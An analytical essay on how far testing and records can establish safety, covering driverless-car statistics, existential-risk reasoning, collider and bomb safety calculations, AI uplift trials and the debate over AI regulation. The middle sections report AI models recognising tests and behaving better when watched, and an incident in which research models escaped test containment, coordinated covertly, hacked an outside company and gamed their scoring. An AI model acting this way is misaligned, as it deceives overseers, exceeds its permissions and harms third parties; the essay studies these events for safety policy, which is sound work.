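Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving alone before selling them. Their calculation assumes that nothing is known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineering mailing list, objects that developers always take precautions that give some confidence in a car before it is tested, and that the value of the test miles depends heavily on that confidence. Suppose a new car is either very good, with 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 3. After 50 million miles without a death, an inspector who initially put the chance of a bad car at 10 per cent should lower it to about 2.5 per cent, while one who started at 50 per cent should lower it to about 19 per cent.

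Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven far enough to answer part of the question. By June 2026 its taxis had covered 271 million miles without a human driver. Based on its figures, they had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers on the same streets would have had about 58. Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

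The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found significantly fewer crashes with injuries, including 96 per cent fewer between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's own researchers did much of this work, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, used crash reports to select the incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer of these than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81 per cent, almost the same as the company's figure. The overall rate was only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco,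 and slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, where the sample was small.

This evidence is strong, but it covers one company. American rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares companies by the kinds of crashes they report, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often their cars crash.

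Even 271 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. They have been involved in a few fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and other stopped vehicles. The company accepts that it can't yet compare fatal crashes statistically. A fleet with a death rate 80 per cent below the 2013 average would need to drive almost 600 million miles to have a good chance of proving that it was any safer than average.

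Waiting for that proof could lead to more deaths. In RAND's 2017 report *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They found that early introduction could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over 30 years, and that waiting did not save lives in the long run in any of the cases they explored. Self-driving cars are especially well suited to learning by doing, because they improve as they drive and a company can correct an error before it has killed many people.

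The argument is weaker for a danger that all the cars share. If a hacker took control of a whole fleet, or a bad software update reached every car overnight, thousands of cars might crash at once. The miles driven would no longer be independent trials, so 271 million of them without incident would be much weaker evidence about the risk than the rule of three suggests.

### When one event is too many

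Suppose a country will accept the risk of a disaster that kills most of its people only if that risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year. To confirm this from its historical record alone, it would need 30,000 years without such a disaster. Even that record could mislead if the disaster would have left nobody alive, because anyone able to look back would find that it had not happened, however likely it was.

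The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2002 article, *Existential Risks*, that "there is no opportunity to learn from errors" with risks that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. People normally see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. After one of these catastrophes there may be no next time, so people would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before anyone had been hurt. Bostrom also thought that human instincts and institutions are poorly suited to this because they developed in response to dangers that left survivors, such as wild animals, wars and epidemics.

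Bostrom's argument seems sound for the final event, and Popper and Wildavsky's case for trial and error also assumed that a society could recover. But people may still learn from smaller events beforehand. In an essay for the IEET, a technology think tank, Steve Fuller replied to Bostrom that a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody. Survivors of a partial disaster could learn from it. This is of limited help, though, because a partial disaster might not come first even if it is more likely.

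Many accidents are preceded by similar ones on a smaller scale. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with the reactor near full power, and about half the core melted. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned colleagues after the first accident, but his warning did not reach the operators there.

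Engineers can also test the parts of an accident separately. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail at once, and each fails less than once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together less than once in a million attempts. Showing this directly would take about three million trials without a failure, but testing the safeguards separately takes only about 300 each. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because if a single fault, such as a power cut, disables all three safeguards once in 10,000 attempts, the true risk is at least 100 times higher than calculated.

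Small precursors are useful only if they are visible and the large disaster would happen in roughly the same way. Pandemics and reactor accidents often meet these conditions. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would not meet them, because its early good behaviour would look the same as real safety. Researchers disagree about how likely such a system is, and a record without incidents can't settle the question.

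### Calculation in place of a test

When nobody can run a trial, scientists may still know enough about the mechanism to calculate the result. Bostrom's first example of an existential risk created by humans was the first atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. The bomb was tested in July 1945, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller produced a fuller calculation in 1946.

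The 1946 Los Alamos report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if it released energy faster than the air lost it. The report found that the losses were greater at every temperature, even on assumptions that made ignition more likely. But it also called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

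Their caution was reasonable, since bomb designers did sometimes miss a reaction. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute very little, but it contributed so much that the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted.

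Particle colliders raised a similar fear, that a collision might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists could also use a natural experiment here. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than any collider can produce. In 2008 a safety group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), estimated that these collisions were equivalent to running the LHC's entire planned programme about 100,000 times.

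By the rule of three, 100,000 safe programmes show only that the risk from one more is below about 3 in 100,000, which is not very reassuring when the planet is at stake. The Earth is also a biased sample, since nobody would be here to study it if it had been destroyed. Physicists therefore looked at other bodies in the sky, which receive vastly more collisions in total. If those bodies had disappeared, people would still have been alive to notice.

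Evidence from cosmic rays also may not apply to colliders. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. A collider smashes two beams head-on, and some of the products may be slow enough to stay in the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this in 2008 by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even a fast black hole. Astronomers can see very old stars of both kinds, so cosmic rays have not destroyed them.

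Mangano later spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which doubts that such a figure means much. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or somebody may have made a slip in the arithmetic. The full probability is

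P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at 10⁻⁴⁰, but one in 1,000 such calculations has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster if this one is flawed is one in a million. The second part of the formula is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶, or one in a billion. That is still small, but it is 10³¹ times larger than the calculated figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in 1,000 instead, the total would be one in a million, or about 8,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

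A flaw in the proof that colliders are safe would not make them dangerous, and nobody has a good way to estimate how likely disaster is if the proof fails. A second argument for safety may be worth much more than extra precision in the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, both will fail only one time in a million. The case that the LHC was safe was strong partly because it rested on observations of dense stars as well as on theories about black holes.

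Nobody has equations that predict what a newly trained AI model will do when millions of people use it, as Konopinski and his colleagues had for how hot air loses energy. Nor has a comparable event already happened in nature. Researchers therefore mostly test whether AI has the abilities that a catastrophe would require.

### Testing what AI can do

The simplest of these tests is a set of written questions. Leading models now do better than experts on some tests of biological knowledge, which is one reason people fear the models could help someone make a biological weapon. But a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may not be able to help a beginner do it. An *uplift trial* measures that help more directly by comparing how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without AI.

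Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who worked alone in a real laboratory for up to eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants attempted tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

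Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, against five (6.6 per cent) in the other group. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or might have more than doubled it.

The trial was too small because the work proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, according to the formula used for the voting experiments.

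Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group, and in one of the easier tasks 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But it fits the other results, and a modest benefit seems the most likely explanation.

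Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better in the one task where the researchers could check this. The models sometimes gave wrong answers, which a beginner may not notice. This could explain why the results differed from those of a written planning task. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that people with its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high on that task as people with only the internet. Opus 4 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial, so the results probably differed at least partly because writing a plan is different from carrying it out.

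The trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. It provides little evidence about trained scientists, organised groups or people with a year to spend. It can't show what newer models would do, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. They published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers released more capable models in between. A trial of an AI model can be out of date within a year, whereas a drug's safety trial remains useful for as long as the drug is on sale.

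Developers have since reported greater concern. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' findings, because a well-resourced group is very different from a beginner working alone. However, Anthropic was judging its own model, and no comparable randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

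### From an ability to a harm

Even a perfect capability test would leave most of the steps to a catastrophe unmeasured. Somebody has to want to do harm, get access to the model, get past its safeguards, obtain what they need and avoid being caught. A model that can help with one step may make little difference if another step is the real obstacle.

An uplift trial measures how often people succeed when they try, but AI may also change how many people try. Suppose five groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. On average, one attack will succeed every 200 years. If AI doubles the chance of success, the average wait falls to 100 years. If it also persuades 50 groups a year to try instead of five, the wait falls to ten years. A trial with volunteers could detect the doubling but not the change in the number of attempts.

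A model's failure in a capability test is also weaker evidence than success, since testers with more time might have got more out of the model. Success can therefore give officials a good reason to investigate, but failure is reassuring only if somebody has checked that the test can detect the capability.

### When a model can recognise the test

A test is also a poor guide if the product behaves differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in diesel cars that detected an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model might do something similar without anyone intending it, because it has learned from its training what tests look like and which behaviour earns a good score.

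In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether several models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. In the same year, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained a model, o3, not to break rules covertly. Covert rule-breaking fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in their tests, but the model's output also referred more often to the possibility that it was being tested. Further experiments suggested that this awareness caused part of the improvement.

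A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can recognise the tests. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. If their tests would catch 95 per cent of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance to about half of one per cent. If the tests would catch only 30 per cent, because dangerous models can often recognise them, a clean result lowers it only to about 7 per cent. Running the same tests 1,000 more times would not help much, since the model could recognise them every time. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean tests put an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate of bad behaviour in tests of that kind, but not in general use.

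Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly monitor real use or build tests from real tasks. They can also look inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent "this is a test" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model behaved somewhat worse. This check is promising, but it depends on researchers having found the right signals.

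### What a near miss can show

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and the tests went so badly wrong that the failure itself became evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

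OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a group that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 copies of the models, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The copies seem to have done this to get a better score. Greenblatt's summary (2026) describes how they found a way to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

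Before this, most evidence that AI systems might escape control came from theory or from situations researchers had staged. This one incident is enough to show that models can get out of a test, work together and break into another company's systems without being told to. It also supports the reply to Bostrom, since smaller failures did come first. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of it. As at Davis-Besse, there were precursors to learn from, but nobody acted on them in time.

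The incident also shows that testing can itself be dangerous. The biologists who fed altered bacteria to mice worked in a sealed laboratory so that a bad result would stay inside it, but OpenAI's tests reached a company that had never agreed to take part. A test of a dangerous ability is safe only if the containment can hold what is being tested, which is harder to guarantee when the ability is breaking out of computer systems.

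The incident's implications for a catastrophe are much less clear. The models broke into computers to improve a test score, which doesn't show that they could have caused a disaster or that they were pursuing any goal beyond the score. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. If true, this is reassuring about those products, but it is the company's own assessment, and those safeguards did not prevent what happened in its research systems.

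One event is also not enough to tell how common such events are. If something has happened once in n independent trials, the 95 per cent interval for its rate runs from about 0.025/n to 5.6/n. For 1,000 comparable tests, that is between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180. The 700 copies do not count as 700 separate events, because they influenced one another. To estimate a rate, outsiders would need to know how many similar tests OpenAI had run and how many had gone wrong in smaller ways. The investigators could not supply these numbers because OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

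One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. It could be, if later models become better at hiding what they do. A year with fewer known failures after the incident would then be hard to interpret, because developers might have fixed the problem or models might have learned to conceal it.

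The cause is also still uncertain, but researchers could investigate it with an experiment. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records and interview staff. It also suggests removing parts of the training data and checking whether the behaviour changes. This would give investigators a comparison group, which a near miss alone cannot provide, but only the developer has the data and computing power to do it.

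## Should AI rules wait for evidence of harm?

Finding the cause of a single incident can take months, and developers keep releasing new models while investigators work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful rules that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people unprotected in the meantime.

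The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find solid evidence of harm from AI-made media, while the evidence about more advanced systems comes largely from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Police can count scams that use cloned voices, for example, but the catastrophes feared from advanced systems have not happened, so there are no cases to count. Several AI companies faced the dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help beginners make biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards rather than waiting for proof that the models were harmful or safe.

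### The case for a high bar

California had the best-known argument about this in 2024, over SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could cause a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people, and take reasonable steps to prevent it. They would also have needed a way to shut down any copies of the model they still controlled.

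Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties, whereas discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people. She also objected that developers had no standard test for determining with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. The bill nevertheless tied companies' liability to official guidance that did not yet exist.

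Lofgren also feared that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if they were held responsible for other people's misuse. Smaller companies would then lose access to technology they could not afford to build. But she supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for public research computing, so she did not oppose every rule that might produce evidence.

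Lofgren then urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, telling him it had "very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from industry groups, more bluntly calls the harms theoretical and the damage to California's economy "all too real".

Newsom vetoed the bill that September and said that AI policy must rest on empirical evidence. But Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, also quotes him saying that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed the state's disclosure law, SB 53.

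Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed a more exact standard in December 2024. Casper and colleagues quote him as saying that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". This is sensible, because restricting a chatbot prevents very little if a criminal can find the same instructions in a library.

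But marginal risk takes time to measure and keeps changing, so a government that insists on a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' before it acts will always be regulating the previous generation of models. The baseline matters too. If each new model makes a successful attack 10% more likely than the previous model did, no single release looks alarming, but after 20 releases a successful attack is almost seven times as likely. Officials applying Casado's standard would notice this only if they kept comparing new models with the computer systems that existed before AI.

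An official using the C/H rule to weigh a catastrophe also needs an estimate of its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a usable estimate for existential risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes by similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it.

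The remaining source of evidence is expert judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median for "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods, was 0.38 per cent. Participants had months to persuade one another and a financial incentive to do so, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a forecaster's track record would not settle who was right. One forecaster always states the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never gives a probability below 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Very few ordinary forecasts concern events that rare, and the mistake barely affects the usual scores. Telling the two forecasters apart would therefore take around 100 million forecasts with one common score,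 and about a trillion with another.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use such numbers to justify restricting AI development. They prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. In later work they argue for resilience, in much the same sense as Wildavsky, and say that policy should aim to reduce uncertainty.

Their criticism of the numbers is convincing, but it matters much more for some policies than for others. Suppose a measure would prevent the catastrophe and costs 1 per cent as much as the catastrophe would. It is worthwhile if the AI experts' estimate of 3 per cent is right, but not if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is. A measure that costs 0.1 per cent as much as the catastrophe is worthwhile on either estimate. Officials therefore need a reliable estimate of the probability before they halt AI development, but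 a very rough one may be enough for a reporting rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they add that restrictions on development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a judgement about an event with no precedent. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know a restriction would increase it.

### The case for acting first

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. It argued that companies should develop powerful AI systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. This put the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread group had wanted for other technologies. Under the proposal, companies would use the six months to agree on safety rules that outsiders could check, and governments would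 impose a moratorium if the companies refused to stop.

No leading developer announced a pause. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) replied that people most needed a pause on "dystopian AI thinking". It also described the letter as a call to freeze AI research and deployment, though the letter asked developers only to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The best reason not to wait is that nobody knows where the danger begins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt, argues against pausing later because researchers cannot reliably predict when AI will acquire dangerous abilities, so a government that plans to stop just short of the threshold may overshoot it. This argument is strong if the mistake would be irreversible, but it gives little help in choosing the limit. If the threshold is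 unknown, a stricter limit is always safer, and the argument alone does not show when the lost benefits have become too large.

Most supporters of SB 1047 wanted far less than a halt. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it required no licence.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Tokson (2024) replied that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a huge amount of existing law. Governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities.

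He also argued that experts don't invent their estimates of extinction risk, because they can divide the event into stages and compare each with something that has happened. For example, computers already beat people at chess and Go, one AI system that was supposed to sort data learned to delete it instead, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. Experts can then multiply the probabilities of the stages to estimate the overall risk.

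These comparisons make the risk easier to think about, but multiplying the estimates compounds their errors. If the estimate for each of three stages could be three times too high, the result could be 27 times too high. Tokson also says that most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more. The largest survey of the time found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents did, depending on the question's wording.

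Because the probabilities are so uncertain, Tokson recommends *maximin*, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He would use it only for technologies with a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe.

| | If the technology is safe | If the technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it | 10 | −1,000 |
| Forbid it | 0 | 0 |

*Value to society of each choice, in arbitrary units.*

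The worst result is −1,000 if the technology is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden, so maximin means forbidding it. But allowing it is better on average whenever the chance of danger is below about 1 per cent. If the chance were one in a billion, following maximin would still mean giving up a nearly certain gain of 10 to avoid an average loss of a millionth of a unit. Without a limit, the rule lets anyone stop a technology by imagining a terrible enough disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a related way of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of infinite punishment outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. They were criticising calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, but the objection applies even more strongly to maximin because it ignores probability altogether.

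Tokson's limit to nontrivial risks rules out most imaginary disasters. Somebody still has to judge which risks are probable enough to count as nontrivial, but that is easier than estimating the exact probability. Officials might agree that a risk exceeds one in 1,000 while disagreeing about whether it is 1 or 10 per cent.

The rule also doesn't help when either choice could end in catastrophe. Restricting AI in one country might let a less careful country take the lead, or delay a defence against a pandemic. Sunstein made the same objection to the strong precautionary principle.

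Another problem is that most safety laws make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. SB 1047 would have been one of them. Since the worst outcome would have been a catastrophe with or without the bill, maximin gives no reason to favor or oppose it. Tokson avoids this by saying that a rule is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. That is reasonable, but it is closer to the reasoning behind buying insurance than to maximin. People insure their houses because a fire would be ruinous and is likely enough to justify the premium.

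### Rules that produce evidence

A government can also require companies to gather more evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that it should do this first, because the evidence it already has is biased. Companies decide what to disclose, as Microsoft did after Bing Chat threatened its users. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model to avoid openly hostile statements about a group, but the model may still make subtler prejudiced associations that a simple test misses. A harm with no precedent leaves no evidence until it happens.

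Safety tests can mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a study of benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, that developers use to show that a model is harmless. Many of these benchmarks mostly measured how capable the model was, so a company could improve its safety scores just by building a more capable model.

Some of these biases also hide benefits. If AI tutors improved pupils' understanding of mathematics, that would also be hard to measure, and there is no record of cures that nobody has found. But companies have much more reason to publicise benefits than to look for harms. Another study that Casper and colleagues cite examined 100 influential machine learning papers and found far more emphasis on performance than on users' rights. On balance, the existing evidence probably understates the risks, though nobody can say by how much.

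Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers can do with their systems, while *process regulation* limits how they do it, mainly by requiring tests, records and reports. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner.

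They list 15 goals for such rules, including a public register of advanced models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports on serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the goals and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. California and other states have since passed some of the missing rules.

Compulsory records would also change what companies write down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help an opposing lawyer. If every developer had to document its risks, an engineer who recorded such a fault would be less of a legal liability to the company. They would also let courts compare a company's records with those of its competitors, so that a firm with unusually poor precautions would have to explain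 them.

They consider two objections to reporting rules. The first is that the paperwork would be too burdensome. They reply that it is far less burdensome than a restriction and that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. The second objection is that reporting rules will lead to restrictions. They reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers that restrictions were necessary, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

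The second reply is good in principle, though a genuine test result can still mislead lawmakers, as it did with saccharin. The first reply depends on what the process involves. A form that takes an afternoon does not restrict a product, but a six-month outside assessment keeps it off the market for that long if the company has to wait for the result. The testing duties that contributed to the drug lag also sound like process regulation.

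Casper and colleagues were arguing partly against *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers. The article called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies, and proposed four milestones, including research on marginal risk and a plan matching policies to possible future conditions. Casper and colleagues found the milestones too vague to guide anyone and feared that industry would use them as an excuse for delay.

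The positions were closer than their tone suggests. Casper and colleagues also accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a restriction, and the 2024 article favoured registering models and reporting incidents, though it did not specify how regulators should bring this about.

In July 2025 all 17 researchers and three others published a more definite proposal. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release and to require large AI companies to publish more about their safety practices. They also asked for monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for independent researchers. They wrote that policymakers should not remain idle while evidence was thin. But they emphasized marginal risk more than Casper and colleagues do, and warned against relying entirely on computing power to decide which companies a rule covers. Casper and colleagues are more willing to use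 such thresholds for reporting rules, since the worst mistake is some unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues also pointed out that five of the 17 authors in 2024 had undisclosed roles in companies that AI regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded firms such as Databricks and Together AI. That October the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say which. The 2025 article names outside roles for about half of its authors, including three of those five.

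The authors should have disclosed these roles in 2024, because a lawmaker would reasonably want to know about them. But the roles do not show that the argument was wrong. A year later, the same people, most of whom still had similar interests, asked for compulsory disclosure, which the industry's lobbyists were not asking for. The proposal has since gained wider support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, says that better reporting by leading developers would greatly help research on AI risks.

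### What the disagreement depends on

Much the same argument continued in 2026. In July, more than 200 people, over half of them economists, signed a letter calling for new "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI, as SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) reports. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* objected that the effects on jobs and markets were still mostly speculative. It pointed out that many of the signatories were themselves studying those effects, and that their results could have come before the letter.

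Part of the disagreement is about whether disclosure is cheap. A reporting rule prevents harm only if somebody uses the information. Suppose reporting costs developers £20 million a year and gives a regulator a 1 per cent chance each year of preventing £10 billion of damage. The rule would be worth about £100 million a year. If the regulator has too few staff to read the reports or no power to act on them, the chance might fall to 0.1 per cent, and the rule would be worth about £10 million a year, half of what it costs.

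California's and Europe's new duties have not been in force long enough to show what they cost. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of what disclosure can achieve. Within weeks, OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts that other developers could learn from. But OpenAI published its account voluntarily and limited what the investigators could examine.

The two sides also disagree about whether a catastrophe would give warning. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems were not yet capable of escaping everyone's control with no clear way for people to regain it. The Hugging Face incident five months later is consistent with this judgement, since people regained control. Both sides can cite the incident, because there were warning signs but OpenAI missed them.

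Some of the harms that people called theoretical in 2024 remain so. For example, there is still no public record of anyone using an AI model to cause mass casualties. The risk from AI that improves itself is harder to dismiss. In June 2026 the analyst Holger Mueller told SiliconANGLE (2026) that such AI was only theoretical, though he wanted some regulation sooner rather than later. By then Anthropic had built a research agent from its Claude model to study ways of supervising more capable AI, according to a July article in SiliconANGLE (2026). Researchers can observe and measure this step toward self-improving AI, even though the agent does not redesign itself.

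The likelihood of warning also affects when to slow down. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their speed-limit model to cases where people can use time to make a technology safer, for example through safety research or vaccines. They assume that harms are at least as hard to fix once the technology has reached a large scale as they were before. Slowing down is then valuable because it gives people time both to learn and to fix harms.

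By this standard, the 2023 pause letter now looks premature. Much of what researchers have learned about dangerous behaviour came from models far more capable than GPT-4, so a six-month pause on training such models would probably have taught them little. Developers could have used the time to build defences, but they knew much less then about which dangers to defend against. The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 is weaker evidence that the letter was mistaken, because even if the risk had been 10 per cent, there would have been a nine in ten chance of no catastrophe. Researchers now have specific failures to study, so a pause of the same length would probably achieve more today.

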